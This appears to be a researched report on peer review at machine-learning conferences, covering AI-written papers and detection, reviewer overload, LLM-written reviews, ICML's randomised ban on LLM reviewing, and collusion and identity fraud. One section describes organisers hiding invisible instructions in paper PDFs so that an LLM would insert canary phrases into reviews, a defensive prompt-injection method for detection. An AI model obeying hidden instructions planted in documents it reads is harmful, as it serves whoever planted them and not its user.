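| NeurIPS position track 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position track 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

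None of the 159 FAccT 2022 papers got a high score. They came out before ChatGPT, so any high score would almost certainly have been a mistake. With so few papers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, but that would explain only about 18 of the 273 top scores. The comparison with FAccT 2025 is less useful because it covers accepted papers, and reviewers may already have rejected the ones with the most AI text.

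AI use also rose sharply within a year in both NeurIPS tracks. The position track had far more papers with very high scores than the datasets track, perhaps because AI can produce an argument without running experiments.

The chairs then worried that one AI-written paragraph could cause Pangram to flag a much longer passage. They repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The stricter method also missed more AI text. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, which all scored 100% with the longer passages. With the shorter passages, all ten scored at least 70%, but only seven scored 90% or more.

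The chairs tested whether permitted editing could trigger the detector by having an LLM change a 100-word extract from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the extracts that the LLM had proofread, copy-edited, translated, or heavily reworded while keeping the ideas. It also flagged none in which the LLM had completed 20% or less of the text, but it did flag the uses that clearly broke the rules. Ten extracts are too few to rule out occasional errors, so this test supports the rejections less strongly than the FAccT comparison does.

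### Which papers did the chairs reject?

The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of all submissions, normally without a right of appeal. They rejected 77 solely for scoring at least 90% on the shorter passages. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had further evidence against them, such as an author with several solo papers or another desk-rejected submission. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or made no declaration.

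Another 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90% without such additional evidence. The chairs gave their authors until 15 June to show they had followed the rules. Authors had to provide a version history proving that they had developed the substance before using AI and checked the text afterwards.

The chairs acknowledge that careful users of AI often can't be told apart from careless ones. They argue that authors should carry the burden of proof, because otherwise reviewers have to check text that authors may not have checked themselves. They also say researchers disagree substantially about what the rules should be.

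Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, summarises objections to this kind of screening. One is that it may hurt people writing in a second language, whose disadvantage AI had begun to reduce. Another is that it identifies who wrote the sentences, when readers usually care more about who had the ideas.

Hullman illustrates the second objection with three types of author. Type A authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, type B authors leave much of both to AI, and type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. An accurate detector flags papers by both type B and type C authors, so the chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is about p_B/(p_B + p_C), where p_B and p_C are those types' shares of all authors.

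If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, about two thirds of flagged papers come from type B. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection is worthwhile only when the chance of type B is above two thirds, so the decision is a toss-up. If type C's share is 25% instead, the chance falls to 62%, and a flag alone doesn't justify rejection. Hullman made up these shares for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

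This objection is weaker against the NeurIPS decisions, because the track's rules also banned type C writing, but it matters more for the main question here. A paper that scored 100% probably broke the rule, but the score doesn't show whether reviewers would have rejected it, and the 178 desk-rejected papers never went through full review.

### How reliable are detectors on papers?

Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the company's own false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for scientific papers kept out of its training data. Pangram also flagged no ICLR or NeurIPS papers from before 2022, although it had trained on some of them.

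Independent evidence supports this. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit from the University of Chicago, tested four detectors, three of them commercial. According to the university's business school, Chicago Booth, only Pangram kept its errors low enough for use in official policies across all four AI models tested. The researchers suggest that institutions set a maximum false-positive rate, such as 0.5%. At a conference with 30,000 human-written papers, that limit would allow up to 150 false accusations, whereas Pangram's own figure implies fewer than one.

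These results weaken Shan and colleagues' claim that detectors wrongly accuse too many people. Their argument that authors will adapt is stronger. The Chicago researchers also expect an arms race and recommend regular audits. A detector that works well on authors who don't try to hide their use of AI may fail against an attacker who does.

Emi's analysis of ICLR 2026 found that AI had written more than half the text in 9% of submissions, and that reviewers gave lower scores to papers with more AI text. Emi's company sells detectors, so it has an interest in the result, but ICLR's papers and ratings are public, so others can check it. The correlation doesn't establish that AI made the papers worse, because authors with weak results or little experience may rely on it more.

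### Invented references and unfinished results

The ICLR 2026 chairs used detectors to decide which papers area chairs should examine. Before acting, they required concrete evidence of a violation beyond the detector's score, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, which is a common error in LLM-generated text.

ICLR explains that software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people examined each paper before the chairs desk-rejected it, and authors could appeal.

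The chairs say these cases partly explain that year's high number of desk rejections, but they don't say how many papers had invented references. An invented reference is easier to prove than AI authorship, since anyone can search for the cited paper. But it is weaker evidence about the research itself, because an author may have used an LLM only to format the bibliography.

Some papers contain even plainer signs that nobody read them closely before submission. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders, missing results or notes describing their numbers as provisional. One table carried the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Shah found the papers with an automated search, checked them by hand and left out many ambiguous matches, so there may be more. He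 cautions that such notes don't establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

Shah is also an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, he picked ten submissions in August 2026 that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss their papers with him. Authors from seven of the papers met him. For three of these papers, they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what the symbols meant.

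The journal rejected all ten papers. They were few and deliberately chosen, so they can't show how common the problem is. But their authors included undergraduates, university teachers and independent researchers, which looks more like many people making the same choice than one organised campaign.

### Dilution without an attacker

The formula for filler papers applies regardless of motive. If thousands of people each submit a weak paper hoping it will be accepted, and the chairs keep the acceptance rate fixed, everyone else's chances rise just as they would in a deliberate attack.

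ICLR 2026 gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A fifth of its submissions had no author qualified to review. ICLR says many of these papers were excellent, but among papers that went to full review, it accepted this group at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

If the same ratio applied to all submissions, the two groups' acceptance rates would have been about 15% and 30%, giving the overall 27.4%. If the first group had never submitted and the chairs had still accepted 27.4% of the remaining papers, they would have accepted about 475 fewer papers from the second group. The first group would thus have raised the second group's acceptance rate by three percentage points, compared with five in the example of 4,000 fillers. The true effect was probably smaller, because ICLR let its acceptance rate fall that year.

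Established researchers may therefore have gained some acceptances from the flood of weak papers, though they also had to review those papers. The ICLR 2027 chairs cited spam with "slop papers" as a main reason for limiting each author to 20 submissions. Such a limit can stop one person from submitting thousands of papers under their own name, but it can't stop thousands of people from submitting one each.

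## How overstretched are reviewers, and what has happened to their reviews?

The number of reviewers has grown too, but often more slowly than the number of papers. At ARR, the shared reviewing service for language conferences, submissions rose 62% between the January and May cycles, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). The number of qualified reviewers rose 23%, and the service gained only nine area chairs.

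| Venue | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARR, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1,415 | 1.22 | 7.4 | ACL Rolling Review |
| ARR, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1,424 | 1.61 | 12.0 | ACL Rolling Review |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 1.05 | 13.0 | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | Not given | 1.08 | Not given | ICLR |
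| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 | 1.38 | 14.3 | Kim and colleagues |

Each paper needs about four reviews, so the workload per reviewer is several times the ratio in the table. At ICML 2026, 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, or 5.2 each, compared with 4.2 at ICLR 2026. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says ICLR reviewers had two weeks to review five papers. Many people also review for more than one conference a year, which these counts don't include.

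Journals are under pressure too. The time it took *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) to receive 500 papers fell from about 60 days to 19.

AAAI is a partial exception. Verma reports that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members for 2026 while submissions roughly doubled, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. Conferences have many potential reviewers, since AAAI had 75,000 authors that year and ICML had 76,159, but finding people with enough experience is harder.

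### Who does the reviewing?

The ICLR 2027 chairs argue that a field of stable size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers for every paper, but a fast-growing one may not, because newcomers far outnumber experts. Suppose a researcher needs three years of experience to review well, nobody leaves, and the number of researchers grows at a steady annual rate g. The qualified share is then 1/(1 + g)³. At 5% growth, 86% of researchers are qualified, but at 50% growth only 30% are.

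The NeurIPS 2025 chairs say they had to recruit more area chairs from people who had nominated themselves, so more were doing the job for the first time. They also say the field's topics had changed, and even experienced reviewers struggled with subjects whose expert communities were still forming.

In a survey after ICML 2026, 36% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a question about their PhD didn't have one yet. Reviewers had most commonly reviewed for ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR two or three times before. Doctoral students can be excellent reviewers, particularly of work close to their own, but they are less likely than senior researchers to recognise an old idea under a new name.

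ARR dealt with its May surge by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and assigning more reviews to authors with several submissions. The organisers acknowledged that this could harm review quality. They refused to reduce anyone's compulsory load because they had no volunteers to take over, but they let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty.

ACL Rolling Review attributes the overload mainly to "too many good-faith, properly formatted research papers", and calls it a luxury problem. This is the organisers' impression, and they don't give a breakdown of the papers. It fits the ICLR 2026 figures reasonably well, since submissions there would have grown by 35% even excluding papers whose authors were all unqualified to review. But a paper submitted in good faith can still be weak, and it takes as long to review as a cynical one.

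Some reviewers may also raise their scores after authors reply because they are exhausted rather than persuaded. The NeurIPS chairs noticed reviewers raising their ratings just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Such increases reward persistent authors, although an attentive area chair can correct for them.

### How many reviews does AI write?

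Reviewers with too many papers can hand some of the work to an LLM. In November 2025, Emi estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 15,899 reviews. More than half of all reviews involved at least some use of AI.

The analysis used EditLens, a newer Pangram model that classifies text as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. Pangram tested it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT existed. According to Plagiarism Today, EditLens labelled 12 of the more than 10,000 reviews as AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. The true rate at which it mislabels human-written reviews as fully AI-generated is therefore probably below 0.03%, or about 23 reviews at ICLR 2026.

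The 2022 reviews in that check included none that a person had written and an LLM had then polished, which is an important gap. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified such reviews as LLM-written. The 21% figure is therefore better evidence of how many reviews were in an LLM's words than of how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper.

Some reviewers clearly used LLMs to write their reviews. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space, probably because the LLM couldn't read the figures. Another pasted in the LLM's answer, including its introductory remarks. A third said that information was missing when it was in the paper, and the authors eventually withdrew.

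Fully AI-generated reviews gave an average rating of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi argues that the averages should match if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions, so some must have let AI judge the papers too. But reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient, or may have received different papers. Earlier informal analyses had found AI reviews to be harsher.

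ICLR asked authors to flag suspicious reviews, but Plagiarism Today points out that authors have less reason to report AI reviews if those reviews are more generous. An author gains nothing by complaining about a vague but favourable review, so complaints will mostly concern negative ones.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The ICLR chairs ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Requiring both to agree should reduce false alarms, provided the detectors don't make the same mistakes. Area chairs then weighed the flag alongside other signs of poor quality. The ICLR chairs said they would remove reviewers with repeated low-quality reviews from the pool, but they didn't publish how many reviews the detectors had flagged.

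### What happened when ICML banned LLMs for some reviewers?

ICML 2026 offers much stronger evidence on the effects of a ban, because the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned all LLM use in reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The second let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

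For 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Among reviewers asked in advance, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred limited use and half would accept either. Kim and colleagues ran two comparisons that respected these preferences.

In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed limited use and randomly moved 10% to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review these papers. The rest could have reviewers of both kinds.

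| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban (1,686) | Papers left under limited use (15,191) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews, where 0 is about average | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, average score and average confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Reviews under limited use were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that padding a review with useless text raised its ratings, so the higher ratings may not mean better reviews.

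The second comparison randomly assigned individual reviewers who had said they would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. To compare reviews of the same paper, the researchers looked at 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. Reviews under limited use were 199 characters (about 5.5%) longer. Scores differed by only 0.002 points (95% confidence interval: −0.067 to 0.071), and this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

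### Does it matter that many reviewers ignored the ban?

In the anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban (165 of 732) admitted using an LLM. Among those allowed limited use, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. Respondents' reasons included the number of papers, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed.

The true rate under the ban may be higher than the survey found, because the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught and the best reviewers were more likely to respond. Among respondents, 41% said they had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. In a sample from the second comparison, Pangram classified 48% of reviews under the ban as fully human-written, and 35% under limited use. Some of the remaining 52% under the ban may reflect permitted spelling and grammar tools or detection errors,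 so the real figure could be anywhere between the survey's and Pangram's.

Non-compliance makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks any difference between them. If the policies affect scores only by changing who uses an LLM, then

difference in scores = (share using LLMs under limited use − share using them under the ban) × effect of LLM use on a score.

Estimating the effect of LLM use itself requires dividing the measured difference by the gap in use. That gap is 13 percentage points according to Pangram's figures. Dividing the confidence interval by 0.13 widens it to about half a point in either direction, which is large given that papers' average scores typically differ from the overall mean by about 0.7. The gap is 69 points according to the survey's figures, which would limit the effect to about a tenth of a point.

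Neither gap is fully accurate. Pangram can't detect LLM use when a reviewer uses an LLM to understand a proof but writes the review alone. The survey depends on honest answers, and many of its respondents had chosen their policy rather than being randomly assigned one. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of LLM use on scores only if the survey is roughly accurate.

The calculation also applies only to reviewers whose behaviour the ban changed. Reviewers who paste whole papers into an LLM regardless of the rules would do so in either group, so they contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. The near-zero result therefore doesn't show that fully AI-written reviews are harmless, and it doesn't contradict Pangram's finding that they give higher ratings.

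Program chairs deciding whether to ban LLM use, however, need to know how announcing a ban affects real reviewers, including the many who will ignore it. At ICML, the ban reduced LLM use somewhat and had almost no effect on which papers were accepted.

In the survey, 76% of reviewers who used LLMs said the LLM had improved their reviews, but area chairs' ratings showed at most a tiny improvement. The same share of these reviewers said it had saved time. Of the 160 area chairs who responded, 47% had used LLMs themselves, often to summarise the reviewers' views. ICML had given them no specific guidance.

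### How did ICML punish reviewers who broke the ban?

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught some of the reviewers who broke the rules on LLM use. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that a person wouldn't see but an LLM would read. These told the LLM to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and copied the answer would probably submit both phrases.

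The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instructions and was commenting on them. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban. This makes the method a far safer basis for punishment than a detector that judges writing style.

It flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted the rest of their reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 had to review for their own papers to be considered, and the organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions.

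ICML had warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that breaking the rules could get their own papers rejected. All 506 reviewers had agreed to the ban, since ICML did not apply it to anyone who insisted on using LLMs. The punishment also affected co-authors, some of whom may have known nothing about the review. Area chairs had to find replacement reviewers, and the organisers expected some of the punished reviewers to stop responding.

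The method caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, or just under 5%. If 22.5% of the others also used an LLM, as the survey suggests, it caught about 18% of those who broke the rule. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the instructions, and Agarwal and colleagues say the method was public for almost the entire review period. Some survey respondents already considered it obsolete.

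The same phrases also appeared in 2.9% of reviews under limited use, compared with 1.5% under the ban. The organisers took no action on the limited-use reviews. The difference suggests that the ban discouraged careless copying, although reviewers who dislike LLMs were also more likely to be under the ban.

### Have reviews actually got worse?

The best evidence over time doesn't show a decline in review quality, though complaints about bad reviews are common. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews from different years of ICLR, NeurIPS and ARR, usually taking a random sample of 1,000 for each conference and year. It found no consistent fall in the quality of the median review. Most year-to-year changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the clearest ones, at ICLR 2021, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, were slight improvements.

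Review forms have changed over the years, so the researchers had an LLM reorganise each review into a list of separate points. They then measured six things: the review's length, the number of points, the number of requests to the authors, how easily authors could act on the comments, how closely the comments related to the paper, and how often the reviewer referred to a specific section, figure or line. The quality score is the average of the six, each scaled from 0 to 1.

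The score agrees fairly well with human judgment. Its correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was 0.6 on a set of 100 reviews, and its correlation with the researchers' own annotators ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. The highest-scoring review was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The lowest-scoring review, from ICLR 2019, well before ChatGPT, said only "I will add it tomorrow" and rated the paper just above the acceptance threshold.

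However, none of the six measures captures whether the reviewer is right. A review that demands an experiment the paper already includes could score well for making a specific, actionable request. LLMs are also good at writing long, orderly reviews with many requests, so growing AI use could raise the score while reviewers read less carefully. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss a decline and that people could game the score.

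The data have gaps too. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ARR needs consent from both authors and reviewers, so bad reviews may be missing. Even for ICLR, the researchers left out withdrawn papers. They also checked whether the worst reviews had deteriorated while the median held steady, but found no consistent decline in the bottom tenth either.

Complaints could rise just because there are more papers, even if review quality hasn't fallen. Suppose one review in ten is bad and each paper gets four reviews. About 34% of papers would then get at least one bad review (1 − 0.9⁴). That would be roughly 2,500 papers at ICLR 2024 and 6,700 at ICLR 2026, nearly three times as many.

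Average ratings don't settle the question either, because they can fall when papers are weaker or when the scale changes. For 2026, ICLR lowered the rating just below the acceptance threshold from 5 to 4 and left the one just above it at 6. If two reviewers rated a paper just below the threshold and one rated it just above, its average would be 5.3 on the old scale and 4.7 on the new one.

A better test would be to plant errors in papers and count how many reviewers notice them. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Nobody appears to have repeated such a test from year to year, so it is unclear whether reviewers have become worse at finding mistakes or were never very good at it.

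## What evidence is there that reviewers help allies and mark down rivals?

Some reviewers try to help their allies, or themselves. OpenReview's staff have caught people posing as other researchers to review their own papers, and conference organisers have reported other schemes, usually without giving numbers. There is much less evidence of sabotage, in which a reviewer gives a competitor's paper a lower score than they think it deserves, and most of it comes from experiments outside real conferences.

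### Littman's collusion ring

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, drew wide attention to the problem in 2021 with an article in Communications of the ACM. He described a collusion ring, a group of authors who arrange to review one another's papers and score them favourably. The program chairs of an AI conference had discovered the ring and documented what its members did.

Submissions are anonymous, so members of a collusion ring tell one another the titles of theirs. They hide their conflicts of interest and bid to review one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those who get the papers write very positive reviews and may lobby area chairs in private. Littman wrote that some colluders had sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Others temporarily changed their names in the conference software while reviewers discussed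 the papers, perhaps to avoid being known for supporting weak work.

On the scale ICLR used in 2025, a single friendly reviewer could lift a paper over the acceptance threshold. Four ratings of 5 put a paper just below it, but if one of the four reviewers was a friend and gave a 10 instead, the average rose to 6.25, just above. An area chair may discount the outlying score, which would explain the private lobbying.

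Littman didn't name the conference or the ring's members because he thought naming them could do more harm than good. He reported no penalties and warned that organisers might never hold colluders to account without better investigative tools. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), he wanted conferences to suspend offenders but didn't think they should lose their jobs.

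Littman's account is second-hand, and the program chairs haven't published the analysis he trusted. Times Higher Education adds that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, but it doesn't name the conferences either. After the article appeared, many researchers sent Littman unverified reports of similar behaviour elsewhere in computer science and in the review of grant applications.

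### An official finding in computer architecture

Littman also mentioned a case involving the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a conference on processor design. Official bodies investigated the case twice.

The first committee examined how the conference had reviewed one accepted paper, after anonymous emails about it circulated in the field. It found no evidence of misconduct in the review, according to *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, a notice from ACM SIGARCH, the ACM's computer architecture group. In February 2020, the ACM and the engineering society IEEE began a second inquiry. The committee for that inquiry was drawn from outside computer architecture and had help from lawyers and professional investigators, according to ACM SIGARCH's *An update from Joint Investigative Committee (JIC)*.

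A year later, ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reported that several people had violated its publication policies. Their penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

This is an official finding of misconduct, but it comes from a different field and a much smaller conference. It also suggests that a first inquiry may miss a lot, although the second inquiry had a broader scope. ACM SIGARCH separately reported allegations about other conferences, including that people had asked reviewers to support a paper under review.

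### Reviewers who posed as someone else

The best-documented cases at AI conferences involve stolen identities. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok et al., 2025) describes 94 fake reviewer and area chair profiles that OpenReview's staff found while investigating several conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. The investigations took a great deal of staff time. The paper doesn't describe what first made the profiles look suspicious.

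The impostor signed up to review under a real researcher's name, listing that person's employer and publications but an email address the impostor controlled. The program chairs checked the publications and concluded that the applicant was qualified. The impostor then tried to get assigned to their own papers, either by bidding on them or by editing the fake profile or a paper's text so the two looked more alike. If this worked, they could give their own paper a glowing review. Some people created several fake profiles to improve their chances, and others teamed up to review each other's work.

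Requiring a university email address did not prevent impersonation. All 94 impostors had confirmed their email addresses by clicking on a link sent to them. Of those addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an account holder could choose one that resembled another person's name.

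Nihar Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview had blocked all 94 profiles "before they could do any real damage" (*University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review*, 2025). The profiles are therefore good evidence that people tried to cheat, but not that cheating got any papers accepted. Shah and colleagues point out that many conferences automatically invite the previous year's reviewers, so an undetected impostor may be invited back every year.

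### Pacts between strangers

In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its community that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, that people were trying to coordinate their bids outside the conference system. In such a pact, two authors arrange to review each other's papers. AAAI changed its assignment software to block pairs who had bid on each other's papers, and repeated an earlier warning that penalties could range from desk rejection to bans of several years. It described the evidence only as suggestive, and does not appear to have announced any penalties since.

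In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) report finding public posts on social platforms in which reviewers looked for partners who would bid on each other's papers and give them high scores if assigned to them. The paper reproduces three of the threads. The posts named a conference and usually a research area. Some people who replied worried about being reported. One pointed out that a partner who had been assigned the paper would have no reason to keep the promise.

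Readers can't check the posts because Xing and Brian translated and paraphrased them and removed the conference names. The posts are also only offers, so they don't show that anyone was assigned a partner's paper or inflated a score.

### What happened when reviewers' names leaked?

In November 2025, a software flaw let people look up the names of reviewers, area chairs and authors across the conferences that used OpenReview. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), a post on a software company's blog, quotes OpenReview's statement that a search function returned the names without checking whether the person asking had permission to see them. At the time, ICLR 2026 authors and reviewers were in the middle of their discussion period.

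The timeline comes from ICLR's statement after the incident and its later retrospective. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | The flaw appeared around the start of the discussion period |
| 11 November | Earliest date on which, according to reports ICLR received, someone may have exploited it |
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR learned of the flaw and alerted OpenReview |
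| 27 November, 11:10 | OpenReview fixed it |
| 27 November, 12:09 | ICLR learned that data on about 10,000 of its submissions was circulating, and asked websites to remove it |
| 27 November, 16:30 | ICLR stopped reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 28 November, 5:30 | ICLR found that someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers |
| 28 November, 21:30 | Reviews and scores were back to their state before the discussion period |
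| 28 November, 23:00 | Every paper had a new area chair |
| 1 December | All known public copies of the data were offline |

The statement says the data covered 45% of the conference, which implies a total of at least 22,000 papers. ICLR later reported only 19,525 valid submissions, so the chairs were probably also counting incomplete or invalid ones.

ICLR received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Its investigation found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. The chairs didn't say who these people were or whose papers they wanted to help.

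The chairs considered starting over with new reviewers, but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Resetting the scores removed honest changes as well as any made under pressure. The new area chairs therefore had to read the authors' replies and the unfinished discussions, and judge how each discussion would have ended. They had until 6 January to make their recommendations.

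ICLR writes in its retrospective that it banned every community member it found to have taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and desk-rejected their papers. It doesn't say how many people it banned, only that many of the cases involved people from outside the community. OpenReview banned the person who collected and released the data. Other conferences, including NeurIPS and ACL, threatened to penalize anyone who used the leaked names. NeurIPS did so in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, and ACL warned of bans lasting several years.

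The chairs found that reviewers' opinions predicted acceptance about as well as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. That is some reassurance about the conference as a whole, but individual papers could still have benefited from cheating. The reset also couldn't remove the effect of a pact made before the reviews were written, because the pact would already have inflated the original scores.

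### How much does anonymity protect?

Anonymity should let reviewers criticise a paper without fear of its authors. ICLR began receiving reports of threats as soon as the names leaked, which suggests that anonymity had been preventing at least some of this pressure. But the leak also drew attention to misconduct, so people may have reported things they would otherwise have ignored.

Anonymity does much less to stop colluders, who tell each other which papers are theirs. It can even help them, because readers of the reviews can't see that a paper's most enthusiastic reviewer is a friend of its author. Authors often aren't anonymous in practice. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) notes that a large share of ICLR 2026 authors had put their papers on a public preprint site before review started.

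The same study describes calls after the leak to make review fully open. Publishing reviewers' names would make some pacts easier to spot. But it would also permanently expose honest reviewers to the kind of pressure they faced in November 2025, and junior researchers have the most to lose from offending senior colleagues.

Keeping reviewers' names secret is hard even without a software flaw. *ECHO* (2026) tests whether someone could link an anonymous review to the reviewer's papers using only the published texts. It uses a platform where reviewers' names are public, so that the links can be checked, and concludes that releasing several related texts poses a privacy risk.

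An attacker also used a flaw in another review platform, HotCRP, to download about 500 papers submitted to the computer security conference CCS, according to *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026). The attack didn't expose any names.

### Do reviewers mark down their rivals?

No AI conference appears to have publicly confirmed that a reviewer sabotaged a rival's paper. Sabotage would be hard to prove because honest reviewers disagree so often that one harsh review of a good paper is not unusual.

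Reviewers also have less to gain from sabotage than from collusion. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers and accepts 5,000. If a reviewer gets one good paper rejected, this frees one place for the roughly 15,000 other rejected papers, so the reviewer's own paper would have, on average, about a 1 in 15,000 chance of getting it. In collusion, a friend's inflated score goes directly to the reviewer's own paper.

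A reviewer would gain more from sabotaging a rival's paper if an area chair accepted a fixed share of a small batch. With 13 papers and three places, keeping out one paper that would have been accepted would open a place for one of about ten others, so sabotage could help a reviewer whose own paper was in the batch. A reviewer may also want to delay a rival who is about to publish the same idea, whatever the acceptance rate.

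Experiments show that people behave this way when the incentive is strong enough. In a 2016 laboratory study by Balietti and colleagues, participants created images, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. In the competitive version, participants whose images were accepted shared a fixed reward, so each acceptance left less for the others. Reviews in this version were less fair, and reviewers agreed with one another less. The researchers concluded that "competition incentivizes reviewers to behave strategically". *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) quotes this conclusion as a reason to redesign conference review.

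The art game shows that direct competition can change how people judge others, but it gave participants a much more direct incentive to mark down rivals than a large conference does. A participant lost money whenever a rival succeeded, whereas a NeurIPS author is barely affected by one more accepted paper. Conference reviewers also have to justify their scores in writing to an area chair. But a publication can matter far more to a career than a small laboratory payment, so the experiment could understate the temptation when two researchers are direct rivals.

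*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a statistical test for detecting this kind of behaviour. It covers situations in which people rank some of their peers' work and an organiser combines the rankings into a final order, as when students grade one another on a curve. Someone can then move up by ranking strong competitors near the bottom. The test is mathematically guaranteed to limit false accusations.

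The researchers tried the test on data from an experiment that encouraged participants to rank strategically, and on partly simulated data. It detected manipulation well. Because the experiment encouraged strategic behaviour, it doesn't show how many people would do it unprompted. The test would also be harder to use at a conference, where each reviewer scores only a handful of papers and the organisers don't combine the scores into one strict ranking.

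### Why does nobody know how common collusion is?

The only number available is Shah's rough guess about fake identities. He told Retraction Watch that, based on his experience with AI conferences, about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At ICLR 2026, that would be about 90 profiles, almost as many as OpenReview found in all its investigations. The guess doesn't cover people who collude under their own names, who may well be more numerous because they don't need to steal an identity.

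Colluders are hard to count because they behave much like honest specialists. In a small research area, people naturally want to review one another's papers, and some will sincerely admire what they read. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *CABAL* that nobody can rerun the same conference without the colluders to see what would have changed.

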